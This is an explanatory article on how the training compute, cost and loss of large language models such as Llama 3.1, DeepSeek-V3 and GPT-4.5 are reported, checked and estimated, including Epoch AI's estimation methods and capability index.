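Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with a long paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It gives the model's size as 405 billion parameters, its training text as 15.6 trillion tokens and its compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token produces the same total:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 120 times GPT-3's compute and nearly twice the usual estimate for GPT-4.

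The hardware figures fit this total. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips and reached 38 to 43 percent of their peak speed. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each chip reached with all 16,384 running, the run would take 67 days. Breakdowns made it longer, though Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training despite 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours, or 78 days on 16,384 chips.

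Meta describes the data by type only: about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. The text runs to the end of 2023. Meta changed the mix during the run, for example by adding more mathematics and newer web pages.

To choose the model's size, Meta fitted its own scaling law. It set several compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each one, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. For each budget it drew a parabola through the held-out losses and took the lowest point as the best split between size and data. It then fitted a formula for the best number of tokens:

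tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta reports that extending this formula to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The printed constants instead give 10.5 trillion tokens, which would mean a model of about 600 billion parameters. Rounding explains only part of the gap. An exponent of 0.538 would reproduce Meta's result. Anyone who reuses the printed formula at a large scale will get the wrong size, as with the Chinchilla constants.

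Meta's parabolas also show the loss of its small training runs, and Meta gives the compute of those runs in FLOP. Its account of pretraining has no loss for the 405-billion-parameter model, which used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. OpenAI included GPT-4 in its loss plot but hid the compute scale.

### DeepSeek-V3 and V4

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China. A later paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the data as web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, with no synthetic text added on purpose, but DeepSeek does not give the proportions.

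Unlike Meta, DeepSeek printed a loss for its finished base model. It measured bits per byte on the test portion of the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020, and ran three other base models on the same text:

| Base model | Active parameters | Bits per byte on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 0.606 |
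| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 0.638 |

DeepSeek, a competitor, reported the Llama 3.1 loss that Meta had left out of its account of pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 came within about 1 percent of that loss with less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek published training curves only for two smaller test models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, to show that training in 8-bit arithmetic gave almost the same loss as training in 16-bit.

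*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. The rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash. The account of pretraining includes no chip-hours, cost, training curve or Pile result, so DeepSeek disclosed less about V4 than about V3.

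DeepSeek does describe problems with V4's loss. V3's training needed no rollbacks, but V4's loss repeatedly jumped, and DeepSeek had to return to earlier saved states. It eventually built a system that detected a jump, went back a short way and temporarily changed the training procedure. The rule counts each of the 33 trillion tokens once, so it leaves out the repeated work.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
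|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ | The rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip time | 30.84 million H100-hours | 2.788 million H800-hours | Not given |
| Data | Four types with shares | Web pages and e-books | Types only |
| Loss of the finished base model | Not given | 0.548 bits per byte | Not given |

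### Checking DeepSeek-V3 against its chip-hours

The estimate from the model is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For the estimate from the machines, the peak speed of an H800 in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the same as Nvidia gives for the H100. Running at that speed for all 2.788 million hours, the chips would have performed

2.788 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

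The implied utilisation is 33 percent, or 35 percent without the 124,000 hours of training that followed the 14.8 trillion tokens. Both figures are within Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 percent. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak is twice as high. Against that peak, utilisation would be only about 17 percent, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without the peak it refers to.

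*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, gives measured values of 38.9 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 43.7 percent with a more generous way of counting the attention step, and 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. The speed and the lower percentage imply 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, 12 percent more than the rule's 2.2 × 10¹¹. DeepSeek's count includes attention, which the rule leaves out. Including attention accounts for the whole difference between 35 and 38.9 percent and puts the run's compute at about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

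DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly the 2.664 million hours it lists for pretraining. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total by multiplying the measured speed by the number of tokens, rather than adding up hours from a log. If so, the check shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, and the total excludes time lost to breakdowns.

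### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour and got $5.576 million, which people often quote as the cost of the model. DeepSeek warned that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs. Because it is based on chip rental, it also excludes staff and data costs.

The same report describes some of the excluded runs. DeepSeek tested three design choices by training pairs of models at two sizes. The larger models had 20.9 billion active parameters and trained on 540 billion to 900 billion tokens. If no run served in two comparisons, there were twelve runs, which together used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the final run's compute. At least one other experiment failed. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model using a form of 8-bit arithmetic that needs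 less computation, and training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's dollar figure as an example of how developers usually report cost, and gives the elapsed time instead. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was developed by the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes everything about its models. It took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour per GPU.

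Their figures show how much time a total calculated from training speed can miss. At the reported 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the first 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. The elapsed time was about 980,000 chip-hours, a quarter more, because it includes crashes and other stoppages. DeepSeek described its run as remarkably stable, so it probably lost less time.

The later stages differ even more. DeepSeek lists 5,000 chip-hours for them, about two and a half hours on its cluster. Ettinger and colleagues needed nine days, because they ran each stage several times with different settings and spent a large share of the time on evaluation. Even their total leaves out the work of developing the training method, which they did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

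### How to measure a downloaded model's loss

Anyone with enough chips to run a base model can measure its loss in three steps.

1. Choose a text newer than the training data. Meta's data ends in 2023, so text from 2024 onwards is suitable for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's description of V3's data has no end date, so the safe limit is the model's release in December 2024. A text for comparing several models must be newer than the most recent of them.
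2. Split the text into tokens with the model's own tokenizer and run it through the model. Nothing needs to be generated. At each position, record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
3. Add up the penalties for all the tokens and convert the total to bits per byte.

Suppose the test text is 10 million bytes of recent English. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English, so the text becomes about 2.54 million tokens. If the average loss is 1.6 nats (an invented figure), the total is 4.06 million nats, or 5.86 million bits, which is 0.59 bits per byte. A model can process only a limited length of text at once, and its first predictions in each piece are worse because it has little preceding text to use. The tester should therefore cut the text into the same pieces for every model.

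### What can distort the measurement

A model that saw the test text during training will score too well. DeepSeek's Pile comparison carries this risk, because the Pile had been public for four years and much of its text came from sources that every developer collects. Nobody outside Meta or DeepSeek can search their training data to check. Even recent test text may overlap with the training data, since new web pages quote old ones and new programs copy old code.

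Formatting can raise a model's loss for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts language. Meta removed all markdown, the symbols that mark headings and bold type, from its web data, so a test text full of them would differ from the web text Llama was trained on. DeepSeek's tokenizer merges punctuation with the line break that follows, and cutting a text between the two produces token sequences that were rare in training. DeepSeek randomly split some of the merged tokens during training to reduce this effect.

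The mix of training data also affects loss, so a test in Chinese would favour DeepSeek over Meta. In DeepSeek's comparison, Qwen2.5 72B had a higher loss than DeepSeek-V2 on the Pile but scored better on most benchmarks, including 54.4 against 43.4 on competition mathematics problems. Loss on one collection of text can therefore rank base models in the wrong order of ability.

### Magic's comparison of open base models

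In its September 2026 blog post *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic, a small company that develops coding models, compared its unreleased base model with four downloadable ones. It tested them on private code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems.

| Base model | Compute in FLOP | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics solutions |
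|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 6.60 × 10²⁴ | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2.95 × 10²⁴ | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.55 × 10²⁴ | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
| Magic, smaller run | 1.58 × 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, largest run | 1.63 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

The last three columns give bits per byte. Magic calculated every compute figure with the usual rule and counted the open models' active parameters from the downloaded files.

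Magic deleted any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its own training data. It extracted the test texts with different software from that used for its training text, because a model can learn the quirks of a particular program. It ran the open models with two standard programs on two kinds of chip, found faults in some set-ups, and had another company, Fireworks, confirm the probabilities. A tester using only one program could have reported such a fault as a property of the model.

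Magic then fitted a scaling curve to its own runs to estimate how much compute its method would need to match each open model. It estimated that matching V4-Pro on private code would take 48 times less compute than DeepSeek used. This estimate is sensitive to very small differences in loss. Between Magic's two runs in the table, the loss on code fell by 0.008 while compute rose tenfold, so an error of 0.001 in loss would shift the compute estimate by about a third. The estimated advantage over V4-Pro also varies by subject, and is 21 times on mathematics papers and 120 times on computer science papers. Magic aims to build models for coding and AI research, and probably chose its training data accordingly.

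Magic is reporting on its own product, and outsiders cannot check the most important half of the comparison because it has not released the model or the private test texts. For its own runs, it gives compute totals but no parameter or token counts. It could search only its own training data for overlap with the test texts, though any overlap in other developers' data would favour their models. Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, wrote the mathematics solutions, and model-written text may be easier to predict for models trained on similar output. Anyone can, however, repeat the measurements of the four open models on other text.

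Models with similar losses can differ in usefulness. The model from Magic's smaller run roughly matched V4-Pro's loss, but after a short reinforcement learning stage it solved 31 percent of a set of competition math problems, compared with 65 percent for V4-Pro. Magic presumes that its rivals used far more compute on that stage.

### OLMo and fully open training

The Allen Institute's OLMo project publishes records of training as well as the final parameters. For its first models, *OLMo* (2024) lists the training code, the full training text, every measurement logged during training and more than 500 saved copies of the models, one for every 1,000 steps. The institute also released tools that show which text a model saw at each step. A tester can therefore search the training data for a test text instead of relying on the text's date to judge whether the model saw it.

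Ettinger and colleagues link to the public training logs for Olmo 3 and plot the loss of the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models throughout pretraining, alongside the learning-rate schedule. The schedule matters when comparing the two curves because neither run followed its original plan to the end. The team lengthened the smaller model's schedule partway through and stopped the larger model at 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.9 trillion tokens.

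A published loss curve lets outsiders look up a model's loss at any point in training and relate it to what the model could do at that point. The researchers who plotted LLaMA's benchmark scores against its loss had to take their values from printed figures. OLMo's logs contain these values, and anyone can run new tests on the copies of the model saved at the same points in training.

Reuse of the saved copies is easier to document than reuse of the curves. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), researchers downloaded six OLMo models, in four sizes, at successive stages from the base model through each round of later training. Anyone could use the same files to measure how much each round changes a model's loss on ordinary text, which is impossible for most of Cohere's models.

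Published token counts have also made it possible to compare models across developers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) plots the performance of several developers' open models against their training compute, calculated with the rule of six. Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 small OLMo 2 models and 70 open-weight models, spanning 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP, to find which benchmarks reveal progress in small models. Many do not, because small models score no better than chance on them. Bits per byte on the correct answers gave a usable signal at lower compute, so the team could compare choices of training data using models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens. The largest such run takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for the 32-billion-parameter model.

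## Epoch AI's database: how missing figures are estimated and what rests on them

Studies that compare models by training compute need a figure for each model, including those, such as GPT-4.5, whose developers published none. Researchers often take the missing figures from Epoch AI's database of AI models.

### The database and its labels

Epoch AI built the database for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 study of 123 systems, and has since expanded it to more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models each week, and staff try to add major releases within two weeks. A model counts as notable if it advanced the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations, reached a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than $1 million to develop.

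Each record carries a confidence label, which gives a 90 percent interval around the recorded value. Epoch AI applies the labels as follows:

| Label | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figures, or only the chips' utilisation is missing |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | Several details are ambiguous, such as the number format the chips used |
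| Speculative | A factor of 31 | The chip count or training time is itself a guess |

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The version that runs to mid-2025 has 33 entries, and few of them come from a developer's own total:

| Basis of the entry | Models |
|---|---|
| Compute total announced by the developer | 1 |
| Parameters and training tokens | 7 |
| Benchmark scores | 7 |
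| Benchmark scores combined with other evidence | 2 |
| Chips, cost or comparison with another model | 8 |
| No figure, only a judgement that the model passed 10²⁵ | 8 |

Inflection-2 is the only model on the list with an announced total. Another 22 models might belong on the list, but there is too little evidence to decide. Epoch AI also projects how many notable models will pass various compute thresholds in future years, which matters for rules that apply above a threshold.

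### Chips, time and cost

The method based on chips multiplies chip-time by peak speed and utilisation, as in the GPT-4 calculation. Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days of training but not the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 0.3:

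2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

If utilisation is the only guessed input, the error in the compute estimate is small. Typical values range from 0.3 to 0.5, so assuming 0.4 puts the estimate off by a third at most.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is harder because the chip count and duration are also guesses. Epoch AI puts the run at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The chip count comes from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another group's estimate. Each range covers the 10th to the 90th percentile. Epoch AI used them to work out the cost of the run and did not convert them to FLOP, but the conversion is simple. The geometric midpoints are 63,000 chips and 122 days (10.5 million seconds), and with the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.4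 they give

63,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 10.5 million × 0.4 = 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Using the low end of every range gives 9 × 10²⁵, and using the high end gives 7 × 10²⁶. The real uncertainty is narrower than this eightfold spread because the inputs are unlikely to all sit at the same extreme.

OpenAI's total chip stock provides a check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the stock grew at a steady rate, a training run on 63,000 chips in mid-2024 would have used about a third of it, which is plausible for a flagship model, while a run on 100,000 would have used half.

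The midpoints of the same inputs give about 185 million chip-hours, which would cost $370 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI allows for prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, and combining these with the extremes of the other inputs gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024.

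The calculation also works in reverse, when a developer mentions what a model cost:

C = cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI used this kind of evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after Anthropic suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. On H100s at $2 an hour and a utilisation of 0.4, $30 million buys 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold spread, mostly because the remark was vague. The method also relies on the sum covering only the final run, and developers seldom specify whether it does. If the sum included failed runs and experiments, the compute estimate would be too high.

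### Size from price and speed

When a developer withholds a model's size, outsiders can guess it from the model's price and how fast it produces text, because a larger model takes more chip time per token. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total parameters |
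|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | Not given | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 | Not estimated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 | About 400 billion |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 | About 200 billion |

Erdil used an Epoch AI model to estimate how fast and cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, rented at $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. Only a much smaller version could produce more than 100 tokens a second at GPT-4o's price and still leave OpenAI a profit. Allowing for a plausible markup, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2.

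The markup is the weakest assumption. If running costs are proportional to size, doubling the assumed markup halves the inferred size. The starting point, GPT-4's leaked size, is also uncertain. Prices also fall for reasons other than model size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year, and attributes this to economic forces, better chips and better methods. A price cut is therefore poor evidence of a smaller model unless the model is also faster, as GPT-4o was.

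A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to its training compute. If GPT-4o used all 200 billion parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it activated about 16 percent of its parameters, the share for GPT-4 according to leaked details, the rule gives 2.8 × 10²⁴. Erdil also thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o partly to imitate a larger model, in which case some of the compute behind its abilities went into training the larger model.

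### Compute from benchmark scores

When size, tokens and chips are all unknown, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores:

1. Collect the scores of models with known compute on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results across benchmarks.

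The compute estimate is sensitive to small differences in score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI finds that above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 12 percentage points. Rewording the prompt could change a score by 3 points, which corresponds to a factor of 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, in compute. Using many benchmarks reduces this noise.

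Step 3 assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into scores as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. To make this more realistic, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It tested the method by leaving out one model at a time and estimating its compute from the rest:

| Model left out | Actual compute in FLOP | Estimate from benchmarks | Estimate ÷ actual |
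|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, and 90 percent of errors fell between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. The sample is small and contains only models with public training details, so the error could be larger for developers that don't publish them. The method overestimates compute when a developer has unusually good training methods. DeepSeek-V2 scored as well as an ordinary model with 4.6 times its compute, so the estimate was 4.6 times the actual figure.

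A later release date has the same effect. Epoch AI made no such estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out after the reference models, and better methods would have inflated the result. Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher without more pretraining. Kaplan, of Anthropic, has written that public estimates of the compute for the company's models have typically been too high, which fits this bias.

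GPT-4.5 is an exception to the pattern. The list puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores, which is only a quarter of the 2.6 × 10²⁶ implied by the chips and dates. By OpenAI's convention of a hundredfold increase for each whole version number, GPT-4.5 would have used ten times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which supports the higher estimate. The gap could arise if GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than the best-trained models of 2024, because its benchmark scores would then imply too little compute. Transformer wrote that the release was widely seen as disappointing, and reported You's view that OpenAI thought the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Six months after the run, an outsider could say with some confidence only that GPT-4.5 used between about 6 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

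### GPT-5: a ranking without a figure

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. The evidence is not enough to estimate a figure for GPT-5.

According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then made later training much more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required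 more experiments, training tasks and time, while Anthropic was ahead on coding.

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The argument doesn't use GPT-5's actual chips, size or token count. Separately, OpenAI's chip supply rules out the largest training runs. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP, and Josh You told Transformer that such a run needs at least 200,000 chips and probably more. It would have occupied roughly half of OpenAI's stock for three months. GPT-5's training run could still have been somewhat larger or smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the ranking depends on the argument about incentives.

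The figure for GPT-5 also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI counts only the final run, and thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. If a larger model wrote some of the training text, it is unclear whether the compute used to train that model should count too.

### Predicting a loss that nobody published

Outsiders who know a model's size and token count but not its loss can predict the loss with the Chinchilla formula. With the constants as Hoffmann and colleagues printed them, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give

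1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

GPT-3 does better on the size term and much worse on the data term. The constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues give 2.01 and 1.97, which nearly halves the gap between the models, so even the comparison depends on the choice of constants.

These losses are for a hypothetical common text. The formula assumes the same tokenizer, data quality and network design for every model, so it corrects only for how developers split compute between model size and training tokens. It can do this by replacing actual compute with adjusted compute, the amount a model with the best split would need to reach the same predicted loss. Using the refitted constants, GPT-3's adjusted compute is about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 61 percent of what OpenAI used. Chinchilla's split is close to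 the best one, so its figure hardly changes. After adjustment, Chinchilla's compute is three times GPT-3's, up from less than twice.

David Owen's 2024 study for Epoch AI, *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, related benchmark scores to compute adjusted in this way. Owen pooled public models from several developers, fitted S-shaped curves and extrapolated them to larger models. Epoch AI's benchmark method uses curves from this study. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) noted in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that pooling is weak because model families can differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Adjusting for the split removes only some of those differences.

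Later work kept the two steps but measured more of the inputs. For models trained well past the Chinchilla ratio, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicts loss from model and data size, then predicts the score on each task from that loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead uses pretraining compute to predict the best score a model can reach after later training. On models outside the fitted sample, its calibration error was 2.2 percent, only 1.4 percentage points below the 3.6 percent of a baseline that ignored compute.

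### A factor from benchmarks in place of loss

Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of loss. They collected results for 77 base models from 21 families, including LLaMA, Qwen and the code model StarCoder, on eight common benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent.

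Within a model family, these components behaved much as loss does. When a family used the same training method at every size, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. The line's position differed between families, reflecting how efficiently each developer trained its models.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether the components could predict scores on harder tasks. They fitted curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones. The components predicted far better than training compute did on four tasks, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had thought small models could not be used to predict performance. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and found that September that they still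 predicted well for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test on agent tasks, the team predicted GPT-4's results from weaker models without needing to know GPT-4's compute.

The method can also express ability as an amount of compute, by asking how much a Llama 2 model would have needed to do equally well:

log(equivalent compute) = (capability − b) ÷ w

Here w and b are the slope and starting height of the line for the Llama 2 family. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 unit of capability in that family, and another developer's model scores half a unit above the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its equivalent compute is 8.4 × 10²² × 10^0.5, or 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If its developer used 10²³ FLOP, its method was 2.7 times as efficient as Meta's. Without the actual figure, equivalent compute measures the model's capability but not how much compute its training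 used.

Owen's study and this one are now dated because they used models from 2024 and earlier. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in Ruan and colleagues' later test, scores 129 on Epoch AI's capability index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That index, the ECI, also reduces benchmark scores to one number, but it handles gaps in the data. Ruan and colleagues had scores for nearly every model on every benchmark. Developers of commercial models publish scores on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible combinations. They fitted one formula to all of them:

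score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, with σ(0) = 0.5. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope s. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a model 0.25 units above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and one 0.25 below it 27 percent. The fit uses neither release dates nor compute. A benchmark gives little information while nearly every model fails it, a problem Owen also met in forecasting. Ho and colleagues therefore suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests.

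A single number for a model's capability doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. The formula still accounts for 81 percent of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The ECI applies the method to new data and rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 137.6, with a 90 percent range of 134.9 to 139.4. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

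### How efficiency is estimated

Ho and colleagues combined their capability scores with Epoch AI's compute figures to estimate how fast training methods improve. They assumed that

capability = k × ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the method. A model with a higher b needs less compute for the same capability.

They estimated k within families whose developer kept one method across sizes. Only three had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. They then calculated b for each leading model, leaving out those trained to imitate larger ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

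e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

or about six. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on loss, was threefold.

| Family used for k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2 to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1 to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 50× |

The sixfold figure is therefore an average over a range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Without it, the central estimate would be between four and five. The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, an assumption they did not have the data to test. Because k comes from one developer's models, an error in it affects the results for every other model in the calculation.

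### What a threefold error does

The compute figures add a further error, as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 illustrate. Ho and colleagues give them capabilities of 1.60 and 2.09. Reaching GPT-4.5's capability with GPT-4's method would have taken e^(0.49/0.168), or 18.5, times GPT-4's compute. Dividing 18.5 by the factor by which OpenAI actually increased compute gives the gain in efficiency. GPT-4.5 came just under two years after GPT-4, and GPT-4's compute is taken as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

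| GPT-4.5's compute in FLOP | Total efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (a third of the listed figure) | 18× | 4.4× |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (as listed) | 6.1× | 2.5× |
| 1.9 × 10²⁶ (three times the listed figure) | 2.0× | 1.4× |

If the compute estimate is three times too high, the estimated total gain is three times too low, and vice versa. With the 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP implied by the chips and dates, the gain over the whole period falls to a factor of 1.5, and nearly all of GPT-4.5's improvement would come from scale.

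In a trend fitted to many models, random errors partly cancel. An error that affects every model equally cancels entirely, because only changes in b matter. But an error that grows over time distorts the trend. If the compute estimates were right at the start of a two-year period and three times too high at the end, a measured gain of sixfold a year would mean a true gain of about tenfold.

Compute inferred from benchmarks introduces exactly that kind of error, because the calculation becomes circular. If reference models have method quality b_ref, the benchmark method estimates a model's compute as

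ln C = (capability − b_ref) ÷ k

and putting this into the formula for method quality gives

b = capability − k × ln C = b_ref

The benchmark method assumes that a developer's training methods were as efficient as those of the reference models. Suppose a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference models'. The benchmark method would estimate its compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an analyst who used that figure would find no gain in efficiency. For this reason, Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and marks the estimation method in each record so that users can filter them out. The listed figure for GPT-4.5 is probably one of these estimates, so the middle row of the table partly reflects the efficiency of the reference models' methods.

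Exclusion removes at least seven of the 33 models on the list, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so nondisclosure again skews the sample.

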